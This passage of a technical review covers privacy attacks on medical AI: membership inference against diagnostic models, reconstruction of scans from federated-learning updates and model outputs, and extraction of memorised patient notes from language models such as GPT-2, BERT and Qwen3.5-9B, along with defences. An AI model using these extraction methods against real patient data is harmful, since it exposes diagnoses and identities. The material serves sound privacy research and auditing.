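LiRA takes a lot of computation, since these results required training 256 reference models. A less demanding version uses only models trained without the target record, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target. This version found at most a fifth fewer members.

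Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the computation much further with an attack called RMIA, which makes up for having fewer reference models by comparing the record with many others from the same population. For each record, the attacker divides the target model's confidence by the average confidence of the reference models. If the target model gives the patient's radiograph 0.90 and the reference models average 0.60, the ratio is 1.5. The attacker calculates the same ratio for, say, 1,000 other radiographs, and the patient's score is the share of those ratios that are no higher than 1.5. The attacker can easily set the false-positive rate, because a threshold of 0.99 should flag about 1% of non-members.

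With a single reference model on CIFAR-100, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's. The reference model can be one somebody else has already trained.

### An audit of seven medical datasets

Researchers had developed these attacks mainly on photographs and shopping records. In June 2026, Knolle and colleagues published an audit in *Nature* that applied the attacks to seven datasets from clinical practice. The last column gives each model's diagnostic performance on patients outside its training data.

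| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the model predicts | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest radiographs | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest radiographs | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions | 0.85 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or no growth | 0.87 |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Eye disease and its severity | 0.82 |
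| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.94 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital | 0.82 |

The team attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download from TorchXRayVision, an open library. One was trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The attack, RMIA, used a third model from the library as its only reference, so the team didn't need to train any models or use specialised hardware. Each test used 25,000 radiographs from each dataset. The AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

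In these tests, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another. Differences between the hospitals' images may therefore have affected the scores, and Knolle and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with those from standard tests. They add that a real attacker would face such differences too.

To measure the risk to each patient, the team trained 200 target models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was in the training data of 100 models and absent from the other 100, so the team could compare the two groups' confidence in it. Because the attack assumes that both sets of confidence values follow bell curves, the AUC for a single record has a simple formula:

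$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For the radiograph with means of 2.0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.6, the fraction is 1.5 divided by 0.85, or 1.77, and the AUC is about 0.96. If the means were 2.0 and 1.9, as they might be for an ordinary radiograph, the AUC would be 0.55.

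A patient's score is the highest among their records, since recognising one record is enough to identify the patient as a member of the training set. Taking the highest score inflates the results slightly. Even if the attack were guessing, each record's score would vary by about 0.04 around 0.5, and the highest score among a typical EMBED patient's 18 or 19 mammograms would be around 0.57, far below the scores of the most exposed patients.

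In all seven datasets, the attack's overall performance looked close to guessing even though a small group of patients was highly vulnerable. If an attack scored 0.99 on ten patients and 0.50 on 990 others, for example, its average would be only about 0.505. Measuring overall success at very low false-positive rates, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, did not adequately reveal these patients either. Knolle and colleagues therefore want audits to report the risk to each patient.

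Attackers may not need the complete record. For the emergency visits, the team kept 20 of the 64 items a model normally uses, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, and set the rest to zero. For the electrocardiograms, they kept one of the twelve leads. The attack was weaker overall, but some patients still had high scores.

### More exposure in larger models

On the skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or above with the smallest model. About one patient in 10,000 did with a larger network of the same type, and one in 1,000 with a vision transformer, a much larger kind of image model. When the team doubled the width and height of the transformer's images to 128 pixels, the share rose to one in ten. This dataset does not identify patients, so the team counted each image as a different person.

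The larger models were also better at classifying skin images, which gives developers a reason to use them. On CheXpert, the transformers were less accurate than the smaller networks. Exposure again rose with model size, though to lower levels. To save computing time, the team trained every model with the settings chosen for the smallest one. Choosing settings for each model might change both its accuracy and its exposure, so the exact rate at which exposure grows with model size is uncertain.

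### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues then looked at the 1% of records with the highest AUC in each dataset. If exposure had nothing to do with a patient's group, each group's share of these records would match its share of the whole dataset. In practice, some groups appeared far more often than expected:

| Dataset | Group | Excess among the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | Patients with Medicaid insurance | +126% |
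| Emergency visits | Black patients | +31% |
| Emergency visits | Patients with cancer | +18% |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of cancer | +1,179% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% |
| Mammograms | Benign findings | +60% |

An excess of 1,179% means that about one in eight mammograms with a suspicious finding was among the most exposed 1%. The models learned to predict breast density without labels showing which mammograms contained a possible tumour. Mammograms with a suspicious finding still stand out because most in the dataset are unremarkable.

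This fits Feldman's argument that models retain unusual cases because they have few similar ones to learn from. The largest excesses were mostly in groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset. But a group's size correlated only weakly to moderately with its exposure, so size explains only part of the difference. Some groups also overlap, and Knolle and colleagues caution that the differences between racial groups in the mammogram data probably reflect differences in breast density.

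### The case that membership discloses little

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that these attacks are much less threatening than the literature suggests. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's record trained a model. She knows a few facts about Neil and finds that a record matching them was in the training data. Unless the data covered the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data covered everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was included.

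She also can't learn another detail about Neil, such as his income, if several records match what she knows about him but list different incomes. Domingo-Ferrer notes that developers can easily arrange both protections by training on a sample of the population and making sure that people with the same known details have different confidential ones. He accepts one important exception, which is that membership reveals a disease if everyone in the training data has it, even if the records have no field for it.

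He also relies on a review of the attacks themselves, which Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, set out in full. They say that an attack is a realistic threat only if it meets four conditions:

- The target model is not badly overfitted, meaning that its accuracy is at most 10 percentage points higher on training data than on new data.
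- The target model's accuracy is within 5% of the best available, since nobody would deploy a much worse one.
- At least 95% of the people the attack flags are members, even when only one in ten candidates is.
- The attacker can afford the computing, which rules out training two or more extra models.

They reviewed 61 combinations of attack and dataset, covering 13 attacks, and none met all four conditions. Many of the attacks had originally been tested on poor models. Where the original papers gave enough information, only 10 of 37 combinations used a model that wasn't overfitted, and only 12 of 50 used a competitive model. This is a good reason to distrust the reported success rates, but it doesn't show how well the same attacks would work against better models.

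In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues (2026) ran LiRA with 256 reference models against three versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The first used Carlini and colleagues' original training method, the second added stronger measures against overfitting, and the third also started from a model already trained on a large collection of other photographs.

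| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Flags correct if 10% are members | Flags correct if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99% | 95% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 91% | 67% |
| Less overfitting and prior training | 97.0% | 0.5% | 71% | 49% |

The last two columns use a stricter threshold, which the attacker has to set using the reference models. This threshold did not transfer well to the better-trained target models, so the attack wrongly flagged more people than intended.

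They also repeated the training 12 times with the second method, changing only the random starting point. LiRA flagged 4,833 photographs in at least one run but only 367 in every run. The ranking of photographs by vulnerability was much steadier, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between runs.

### How the case fares on medical models

The complaint about poor targets mostly doesn't apply to the *Nature* audit, because Knolle and colleagues took measures against overfitting and their models performed within a few percentage points of published results. Cost is also a weaker objection than it was. The attack on the X-ray models needed one reference model, which was free to download. The team estimates that all the study's experiments would take about 900 hours on a single high-end processor, which a criminal group or a company could afford.

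The objection about certainty is harder to dismiss. The less demanding attack had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, while the near-perfect scores came from comparing 200 models trained with and without each patient. An attacker usually has only one model to test and must estimate the two bell curves from reference models that may not match it well. Even an AUC of 0.96 doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. For the radiograph in the earlier example, a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members would detect membership in only 28% of the models trained on it. If the patient had a 10% chance of being in the data to begin with, a flag would be right 97% of the time, which meets the critics' standard. At 1%, it would be right 74% of the time.

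An attacker who knows where a patient received treatment may start with much better odds than that. A 74% chance that someone has cancer could be enough for an insurer or employer to act on. Jebreel and colleagues themselves say that uncertain results can still provide targets for further investigation.

Neil's defence depends on what Alice knows. If she has only his age and job, many people could match, and he can deny that the record is his. But the attacker in the main *Nature* experiments has the record itself, and hardly anyone else will have an identical radiograph. His defence applies more to the tests with partial records. Those tests measured whether the attack could detect a particular visit in the training data, but did not check whether another patient with similar vital signs would have produced the same answer.

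An attacker who already holds a person's complete record usually has little left to learn. This part of Domingo-Ferrer's argument still holds, and Knolle and colleagues agree that revealing membership may be harmless when a model was trained on a general population. Both sides also agree that membership can reveal a diagnosis when the training data come only from people with one disease. A hospital can check which kind of data its model was trained on before it runs any attack.

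The instability that Jebreel and colleagues found matters mainly for defence. If a hospital ran LiRA once, removed the patients it flagged and released a new model, it would miss many of those at risk, because a different random start would have flagged different patients. Knolle and colleagues avoid much of this problem by averaging over many models, but their scores then measure a patient's risk under a given training method and don't show whether a particular model exposes that patient.

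The two teams' results also differ on prior training. It greatly weakened the attack in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but the most exposed of Knolle and colleagues' skin models had already trained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs. That model was also much larger and had far fewer images in its own field to learn from. Prior training may help, but a hospital shouldn't assume it protects every patient.

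### Protecting records or patients

Domingo-Ferrer concludes that differential privacy is often unnecessary because the risk it removes is too small to justify the loss of accuracy. Knolle and colleagues recommend either differential privacy or strict control over who can use the model wherever an audit finds patients vulnerable to the attack. Federated learning cannot replace either measure, because the attack works on the finished model regardless of where the records were during training.

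In tests on electrocardiograms and mammograms, smaller values of epsilon reduced the risk to patients, as expected. But at an epsilon of 1, the attack's AUC for some patients was higher than the differential privacy guarantee should have allowed, because the guarantee covered each record separately and these patients had contributed several. With $k$ records, the limit on a patient's influence loosens from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. A patient with ten electrocardiograms at an epsilon of 1 each therefore has a total epsilon of 10, which gives almost no protection in the worst case.

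The same distinction affects how to read claims about accuracy. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained private models on 193,311 chest radiographs from 45,016 patients, and on 1,625 abdominal CT scans to detect pancreatic cancer. Each CT scan came from a different patient, so the privacy guarantee for the scans applied to each patient. The guarantee for the radiographs applied only to single images, although the average patient had more than four.

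*Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, lists their results along with those of other teams. Their results are in the first two rows below.

| Images and measure | No privacy | Epsilon of about 8 to 10 | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs, AUC | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 (epsilon 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT, AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.92 (epsilon 0.5) |
| Brain MRI, accuracy | 90.1% | 90% | 81.6% (epsilon 1) |
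| Skin images, accuracy | 69% | 61% | about 43% (epsilon 3) |

The loss in performance varies widely. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues kept it low for chest radiographs partly by starting from a model already trained on 210,652 public ones. At an epsilon of 8, their CT model was not significantly worse than the ordinary one. The skin model, however, lost more than a third of its accuracy at an epsilon of 3. According to the review, an epsilon of around 10 often preserves acceptable performance, especially for images, while an epsilon of around 1 often causes substantial losses, with small or varied datasets suffering most. Domingo-Ferrer's objection to this loss is therefore strongest when the privacy guarantee is strict, as in the simulated warfarin trial, where strong privacy raised patients' risk of harm.

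### Who loses accuracy

The noise in private training is likely to reduce accuracy most for small groups. Suppose training caps each example's effect at 1 unit and the noise is typically 30 units. A group of 1,000 patients can shift the total by up to 1,000 units, so the noise hardly matters, but a group of 20 can shift it by at most 20, and the noise may hide anything the model could have learned from them. Patients in small groups may also be the ones whom membership inference exposes most, and models often diagnose underrepresented groups less accurately even without the noise.

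The evidence for this in medicine is mixed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that private training largely did not increase discrimination by age, sex or the presence of other illnesses. They did find signs that accuracy fell further for difficult diagnoses and for subgroups that were already hard to diagnose. Several other studies in the review reported wider gaps between groups.

However, the review lists only five studies that examined how differential privacy affects fairness in medical deep learning, three of them led by Tayebi Arasteh. An earlier version of the review notes that most studies report fairness at a single privacy level, and that hardly any use training methods designed to keep accuracy similar across groups. Without results at several privacy levels, a hospital can't tell how much privacy it could offer before accuracy starts to fall for its smaller patient groups.

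## Rebuilding images from networks and shared updates (from 2019)

Federated learning does not by itself guarantee that patients' scans stay private, even though hospitals share only updates and no image leaves the building. Georgios Kaissis of the Technical University of Munich said that patient data "should never leave the clinic where it is collected", according to Physics World's *Diagnostic AI algorithm focuses on privacy protection*. He and his colleagues built a system that adds other protections to federated learning.

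In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han showed that gradient inversion could sometimes recover training images from the updates. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the updates might contain sensitive information that such an attack could expose, and the project did not continue. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that each project properly assesses its risks.

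### Searching for the image behind an update

A hospital computes its update from particular images, and different images generally produce different updates. Whoever controls the server also has the current model, because the server sent it to the hospitals. They can start with a random image, calculate the update it would have produced, and compare this with the update the hospital actually sent. They then adjust the pixels to bring the two closer together, and repeat this thousands of times. In symbols, they look for

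$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\,g\big),$$

where $g$ is the hospital's update, $\nabla_\theta L(x,y)$ is the update that image $x$ with label $y$ would produce, and $d$ measures the difference between them. Attackers usually add a term that favours smooth images, since neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar.

In the simplest case, no search is necessary. Suppose the first layer of a network connects every pixel to every neuron, so that neuron $i$ computes $z_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j+b_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the model's error changes with $z_i$. The part of the update for the weight $W_{ij}$ is then $\delta_i x_j$, and the part for the bias $b_i$ is just $\delta_i$. Dividing one by the other gives the pixel:

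$$x_j=\frac{\partial L/\partial W_{ij}}{\partial L/\partial b_i}.$$

If three pixels have values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and $\delta_i$ is 0.3, the update contains 0.06, 0.21 and 0.15 for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. Dividing the three weight values by the bias value recovers all three pixels exactly.

This stops working when the hospital computes the update from a batch of several images, because their contributions are added together. Suppose a second image has a first pixel of 0.8 and a $\delta_i$ of 0.1. The ratio for that pixel is then (0.06 + 0.08) / 0.4, or 0.35, which is neither patient's value. Most image models also begin with convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image instead of connecting every pixel to every neuron. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) extend exact recovery to more of these cases in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical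 Gradient Inversion Attacks*, but note that earlier methods became much less effective with convolutional layers, large images or several examples. Most attackers therefore have to search for the image instead of calculating it directly.

The first search attacks were also limited. According to *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhu and colleagues reconstructed images almost perfectly, but in shallow networks. Their images were at most 64 pixels wide, far smaller than a radiograph.

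### Tests on chest X-rays and retinal images

Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging*, tested their protected system by training a classifier on children's chest X-rays. The classifier performed as well as models trained locally without the protections, and gradient inversion could not recover usable images from it. This is evidence that the protections work, but it does not show that federated learning is safe without them.

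In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues at NVIDIA, which makes software for federated learning, then asked whether the attack worked under ordinary training conditions. They point to batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal values using their average and spread across the current batch. These statistics normally change throughout training, but earlier attacks, including the one in Kaissis and colleagues' study, had assumed that they stayed fixed. When hospitals trained in the usual way, a leading earlier attack failed even on an update computed from a single image.

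The team got around this by using the running averages of the batch statistics, which hospitals often send to the server along with the update and which can make the search more accurate. The team also started the search from an average chest X-ray, made from a separate public dataset, instead of from random pixels.

They tested this attack on nine simulated hospitals that trained a model to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Eight had between 8 and 512 training images and processed them in batches of four or eight. The ninth had one image. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. The average X-ray scored 0.37 against the ninth hospital's image, so a reconstruction had to score higher than that to suggest that the update had revealed anything.

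Only the ninth hospital leaked its image. Reconstructions from the other hospitals generally resembled the real images less than the average X-ray did. A second test with retinal photographs gave the same result. Larger batches made the attack harder, as did more training steps before each update.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably exaggerated the danger. Real hospitals usually train on far more images than those in the study did, which supports that conclusion. But the team tested only one type of network and did not try attacks that use image generators.

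### Which networks leak

Valadi and colleagues tested a wider range of networks on everyday photographs, under conditions that favoured the attacker. The server knew the correct labels, and the client standing in for the hospital took only one training step before sending its update. "Fixed" in the table means that the client's batch statistics did not change during training.

| Network | Images per update | Result |
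|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, newer layer order | 16 | Recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, original layer order | 16 | No recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, original layer order, fixed | 16 | Recognisable content |
| Swin-T | 1 | Partial image |
| Swin-T | 2 | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | 1 | Faint overall colour at most |
| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T | 1 | Almost entirely noise |

The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same depth and size, and differ only in whether normalisation comes before or after each convolution. A design choice made for reasons other than privacy can therefore determine whether the attack works. The team also attacked three object detectors, which locate things in an image, and recovered nothing from any of them in their normal training settings.

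Valadi and colleagues consider reconstruction improbable for most modern networks. They exclude common medical imaging set-ups from this conclusion because these often use small networks and low-resolution images, much like the configurations they found vulnerable. They also tested only one image per setting. A hospital can't assume that its model is safe just because a larger model for photographs proved safe.

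Their conclusion also does not cover attackers who know what the images should look like. An attacker can train an image generator on public radiographs and then search only among the images it can produce. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a study of fine-tuned vision transformers, explains that this leaves fewer values to find. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, while a generator may need only a few hundred numbers to produce one. *GUIDE* (2025) describes an attack that uses diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, and guides each step with the hospital's update. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), such generators have improved reconstruction quality, and other attacks now target large batches or combine leaks from several rounds of training.

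### Servers that alter the model

In the attacks described so far, the server follows the rules and only studies the updates it receives. A malicious server can also change the model before sending it out, so that the hospitals' updates reveal more. One method changes the weights so that each image in the batch activates a different neuron. The images' contributions then no longer mix, so the attacker can again recover each layer's input by division.

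The first attacks of this kind added extra layers to the model, which any hospital that knew the model's design would notice. Later attacks changed only the weights. Some attackers now train the altered model to single out one image, such as an unusually dark one, from a large batch, or to pick out images that match a written description.

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether participants could detect four recent attacks of this kind, all of which had supposedly been hard to spot. They proposed three checks that a hospital can run on each model it receives:

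- Compare the neurons within each layer. Ordinary training makes them differ, while some attacks make many of them nearly identical.
- Run the new model and the previous one on the hospital's own data. An altered model often makes much larger errors.
- Compare the updates that the two models would produce. One of the attacks makes them abnormally small.

The checks caught every attack in 22 combinations of attack, dataset and number of participants. The false alarm rate was close to zero in most of them, but it reached 34% and 24% in two cases with ten participants. Over 200 rounds of training, a 34% rate would make a hospital reject about 68 legitimate models. More cautious thresholds cut the rate to about 4%, or eight models, and still caught nearly all the attacks.

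None of these tests used medical images, and the attackers had not designed their methods to evade these checks. The server also sent altered models only to its chosen victims, so hospitals that compared their copies would have noticed a difference. Neither the checks nor comparing copies helps against a server that only observes, because it sends every hospital the correct model and can analyse the updates in private.

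### Reconstructing images from a finished model

An attacker may have only the finished model, without any updates. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues showed how to search for an image in this case, using a facial recognition model. The attacker adjusts the pixels until the model gives a chosen output, such as high confidence that the face belongs to a particular person. Each category in that model was one person, so a successful search could produce a recognisable face. In a medical classifier, a category such as pneumonia covers thousands of patients, so the same search would at best produce an image typical of what the model classifies as pneumonia. To recover a particular patient's scan, the attacker needs more information about that patient.

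*An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image* (Subbanna, Wilms and colleagues, 2021) examined segmentation networks, which label the parts of an image, such as regions of the brain. These networks first compress a scan into a smaller set of numbers, the model's internal representation of the scan, and then use those numbers to draw the labels. The team used this representation as the extra information and trained another network to turn it back into a scan.

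They used 40 brain MRI scans from healthy people. In each of four rounds, they trained the segmentation network on ten scans and the reconstruction network on the other 30, and then tried to recover the first ten. For scans with the skull removed, the results were:

| Network | Similarity to the right scan | Similarity to other people's scans | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.73 | 0.50 | 30 of 40 |
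| SegNet | 0.61 | 0.49 | 26 of 40 |

The reconstructions were blurry but contained information about individuals, since guessing would have matched about four people correctly at most. However, the researchers gave the attacker the compressed version of each private scan. They suggest that a real attacker might approximate it by studying the model, but did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that compressed scans are still patient data, which would matter to a hospital that sent them to an outside company believing they were anonymous. It does not show that someone could extract a scan from the model file.

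In MeDUSA, the attacker has much less information. Azhar, Thielen and Langlotz (2025), in *Medical Data Under Shadow Attacks via Hybrid Model Inversion*, tried to reconstruct a scan from the scores a classifier gave it, such as its probabilities for different chest conditions. The attacker knows the type of network but not its parameters, and has similar images to train a reference model on. The attacker finds images that get similar scores from the reference model, averages them, and adjusts the average until its scores match those of the patient's scan. Another network then refines the result.

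Across six sets of medical images, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the originals, ranging from 0.55 for skin images to 0.70 for chest X-rays. The classifier had not trained on the originals, so memorisation played no part in the attack, and differential privacy during training would not have protected these patients.

### A patient's image or a typical one

A handful of scores can't determine tens of thousands of pixels, so most of the detail in a MeDUSA image must come from what the attacker already knew. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits by Azhar and colleagues, starting from random pixels gave a similarity of 0.25, while starting from an average of images with similar scores gave 0.70. The final refinement raised the latter only to 0.71.

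Chest X-rays all show ribs, lungs and a heart in roughly the same places, so even an average image looks quite like any patient's. A reconstruction's similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the average image would score. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two scores, and Subbanna and colleagues compared each reconstruction with other people's scans. MeDUSA's scores measure how closely its images resemble the originals, but not whether they resemble other patients' images just as closely.

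Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tried to match their reconstructions to individual images. They used a separate network to find the closest real image across all the hospitals, and counted how often it came from the hospital under attack. The ninth hospital's only image was matched correctly, even with considerable noise in the update. Late in training, reconstructions from the other hospitals looked increasingly like real chest X-rays, but the team could not find any of them in the training data, so a realistic reconstruction may not show any particular patient.

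Valadi and colleagues measured how much of a reconstruction came from the update by starting the attack from the real image with varying amounts of noise added. The attack recovered the image accurately from any starting point with two of the five networks they tested on small photographs, but with the other three the result was only as good as the starting image. An attacker with a good image generator could produce a realistic picture with any of the five, but only with the first two would the patient's details have come from the update.

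Even a blurry reconstruction can be harmful if it preserves a detail that identifies the patient. Subbanna and colleagues note that a rare tumour might do this. A similarity score averaged over the whole image could be low even when the tumour is preserved, because the tumour may cover only a small part of the image.

### Protecting updates and outputs

With secure aggregation, hospitals encrypt their updates so that the server sees only the total. This total resembles an update from one very large batch, which makes individual images harder to separate for a server that only observes. However, *Learning to Invert* (2022) cites earlier attacks that remained effective against secure aggregation, and two of the malicious server attacks that Carletti and colleagues describe can also get around it.

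Hospitals can also keep their batch statistics private, which made Hatamizadeh and colleagues' attack fail. The drawback is that each hospital ends up with a slightly different model.

Adding noise to the updates also works, but the ninth hospital's image remained recoverable until the noise was about 25 times the 95th percentile of the values in the update. One likely reason is that millions of values depended on the same image, so the noise partly cancelled out. The model also became less accurate as the noise increased. Differentially private training stopped the leak too, but reduced accuracy even further. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) argues that existing defences obscure updates without establishing which image details are most exposed, and develops an alternative for medical images.

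Azhar and colleagues found that rounding a model's scores had no significant effect on attacks that use its outputs, although it had greatly weakened the 2015 attack on faces. Their most effective defence mixed each patient's scores with those of the 25 most similar cases, which reduced the average similarity of the reconstructions from 0.63 to 0.24. But the weights are random, and the patient's own scores make up only about 4% of the mixture on average, so a hospital would have to check that the result was still useful for diagnosis. Mixing in even more cases raised the similarity again because the reconstructions began to look like an average image, which is another reason not to rely on similarity alone.

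### Testing for leaks before training

A hospital can attack its own updates before it joins a shared project. Because it has the original images, it can tell whether a reconstruction matches one of them. A failed attack is harder to interpret, since the update may contain too little information or the search may have got stuck on a poor solution.

Valadi and colleagues developed a quicker test that helps tell these apart and needs roughly a tenth of the computation of a single attack. It moves in small steps from random noise to the real image, and checks at each step whether moving towards the real image brings the updates closer together than ten random moves of the same size. If random moves often do better, a search that starts from noise has no useful signal to follow. For the three object detectors in normal training, at least one random move did better at 88% to 97% of the steps,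 and the full attacks on them failed.

It can warn about a model that resists the attack, as it did for two networks. More importantly for hospitals, it did not work on images of 224 by 224 pixels, where the random moves were too weak to compete even for networks that resisted the attack. For images of that size or larger, a hospital still has to run the full attack, and if that attack fails, the hospital learns only that this one did not work.

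## Patient records reproduced by generative models (from 2020)

A generative model normally outputs text, images or lists of medical codes, so if it has memorised part of a patient's record, it can output that part directly. Gradient inversion has to rebuild an image from indirect evidence.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a real passage. Thousands of notes contain the words "the patient is allergic to", followed by different drugs, so the model learns to spread its probability over those drugs. But if an opening appears in only one patient's notes, the training data contains only one continuation, and the model may give it nearly all the probability. Anyone who enters that opening can then get the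 rest of the note.

### Finding memorised text

In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker could find such passages in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, without knowing how they began. The attacker has the model generate a large amount of text and ranks the passages by how confident the model was in them. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big),$$

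where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

Stock phrases also have low perplexity, because every model finds them easy to predict. The attacker therefore calculates the perplexity under a reference model too, as *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes, and looks for passages that only the target model finds easy. With invented numbers:

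| Generated passage | Target model | Reference model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No chest pain or shortness of breath" | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A plausible but invented history | 15 | 20 | 1.3 |
| A memorised history | 3 | 60 | 20 |

An auditor can then search the training data for the highest-ranked passages. Outsiders usually don't have access to that data, so they may never learn whether a convincing note describes a real patient.

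### Names and diagnoses in hospital notes

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) report in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* that the attack on GPT-2 had a precision of up to 67%. They asked whether a hospital could safely release a model trained on notes that still contained names. They used BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and trained it on MIMIC-III, a research collection of hospital records. The names in MIMIC-III had already been removed, so they put invented names in their place in the notes of 27,906 patients.

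The team gave the model sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ____" and ranked the possible diagnoses by how well they fitted. The average AUC was 0.61 for the smaller version of BERT and 0.65 for the larger. Ranking diagnoses by how common they were, without using the name, gave 0.93. On a different list of conditions, even a model trained only on sentences linking each name to that patient's conditions scored 0.78, compared with 0.93 for the frequency ranking.

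Lehman and colleagues also tried the GPT-2 method, generating 500,000 short texts. In 23.5% of the sentences containing both a patient's name and a condition, the patient really had that condition, compared with 12.2% for a standard BERT not trained on the notes. They call this result inconclusive, since the model might have learned which conditions were common in the hospital without linking them to individual patients.

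They warned that their setup made extraction hard, because only about one note in ten mentioned the patient's name and BERT is poor at generating text. They expected larger models, and models designed to continue a text, to leak more.

### What an appointment reminder can reveal

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained it further on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of American family doctors, going through the notes three times. All the patients had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion.

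The team then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and asked it to write a note. To separate memorisation from ordinary inference, they compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it, as Yeom and colleagues had done for attribute inference. The table shows the average AUC for recovering the six diagnoses.

| What the attacker knows | AUC for training patients | Gain over other patients |
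|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, with the name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, doctor, practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The details in the last row might appear on an appointment reminder, where a relative or a billing clerk could see them. With these details, the AUC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For HIV, the gain over outsiders was 0.32, so the model could do little better than guess about patients it had not trained on. About 96% of the notes it wrote copied at least one run of 30 tokens from the patient's real notes, and these copied from 2.8 different notes on average. Details of a single visit could therefore lead the model to reproduce other parts of the patient's history.

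The diagnosis figures cover only outputs that mentioned the condition in question, which for HIV and abortion was about a third of outputs. Every output that identified a patient as having HIV was correct, but nearly half the patients in that test had HIV, compared with 1% in the training data. A model that identified HIV in 30% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't would be correct in 96% of those identifications in the test, but in only 23% if 1% of patients had HIV.

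The amount of copied text can also overstate the harm. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the tokens the model copied were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. About 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% appeared in the notes of over 8,000 patients. But doctors also copy a patient's history from one note to the next. Of the passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes, which gave the model more chances to memorise them.

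### Why the results differ from 2021

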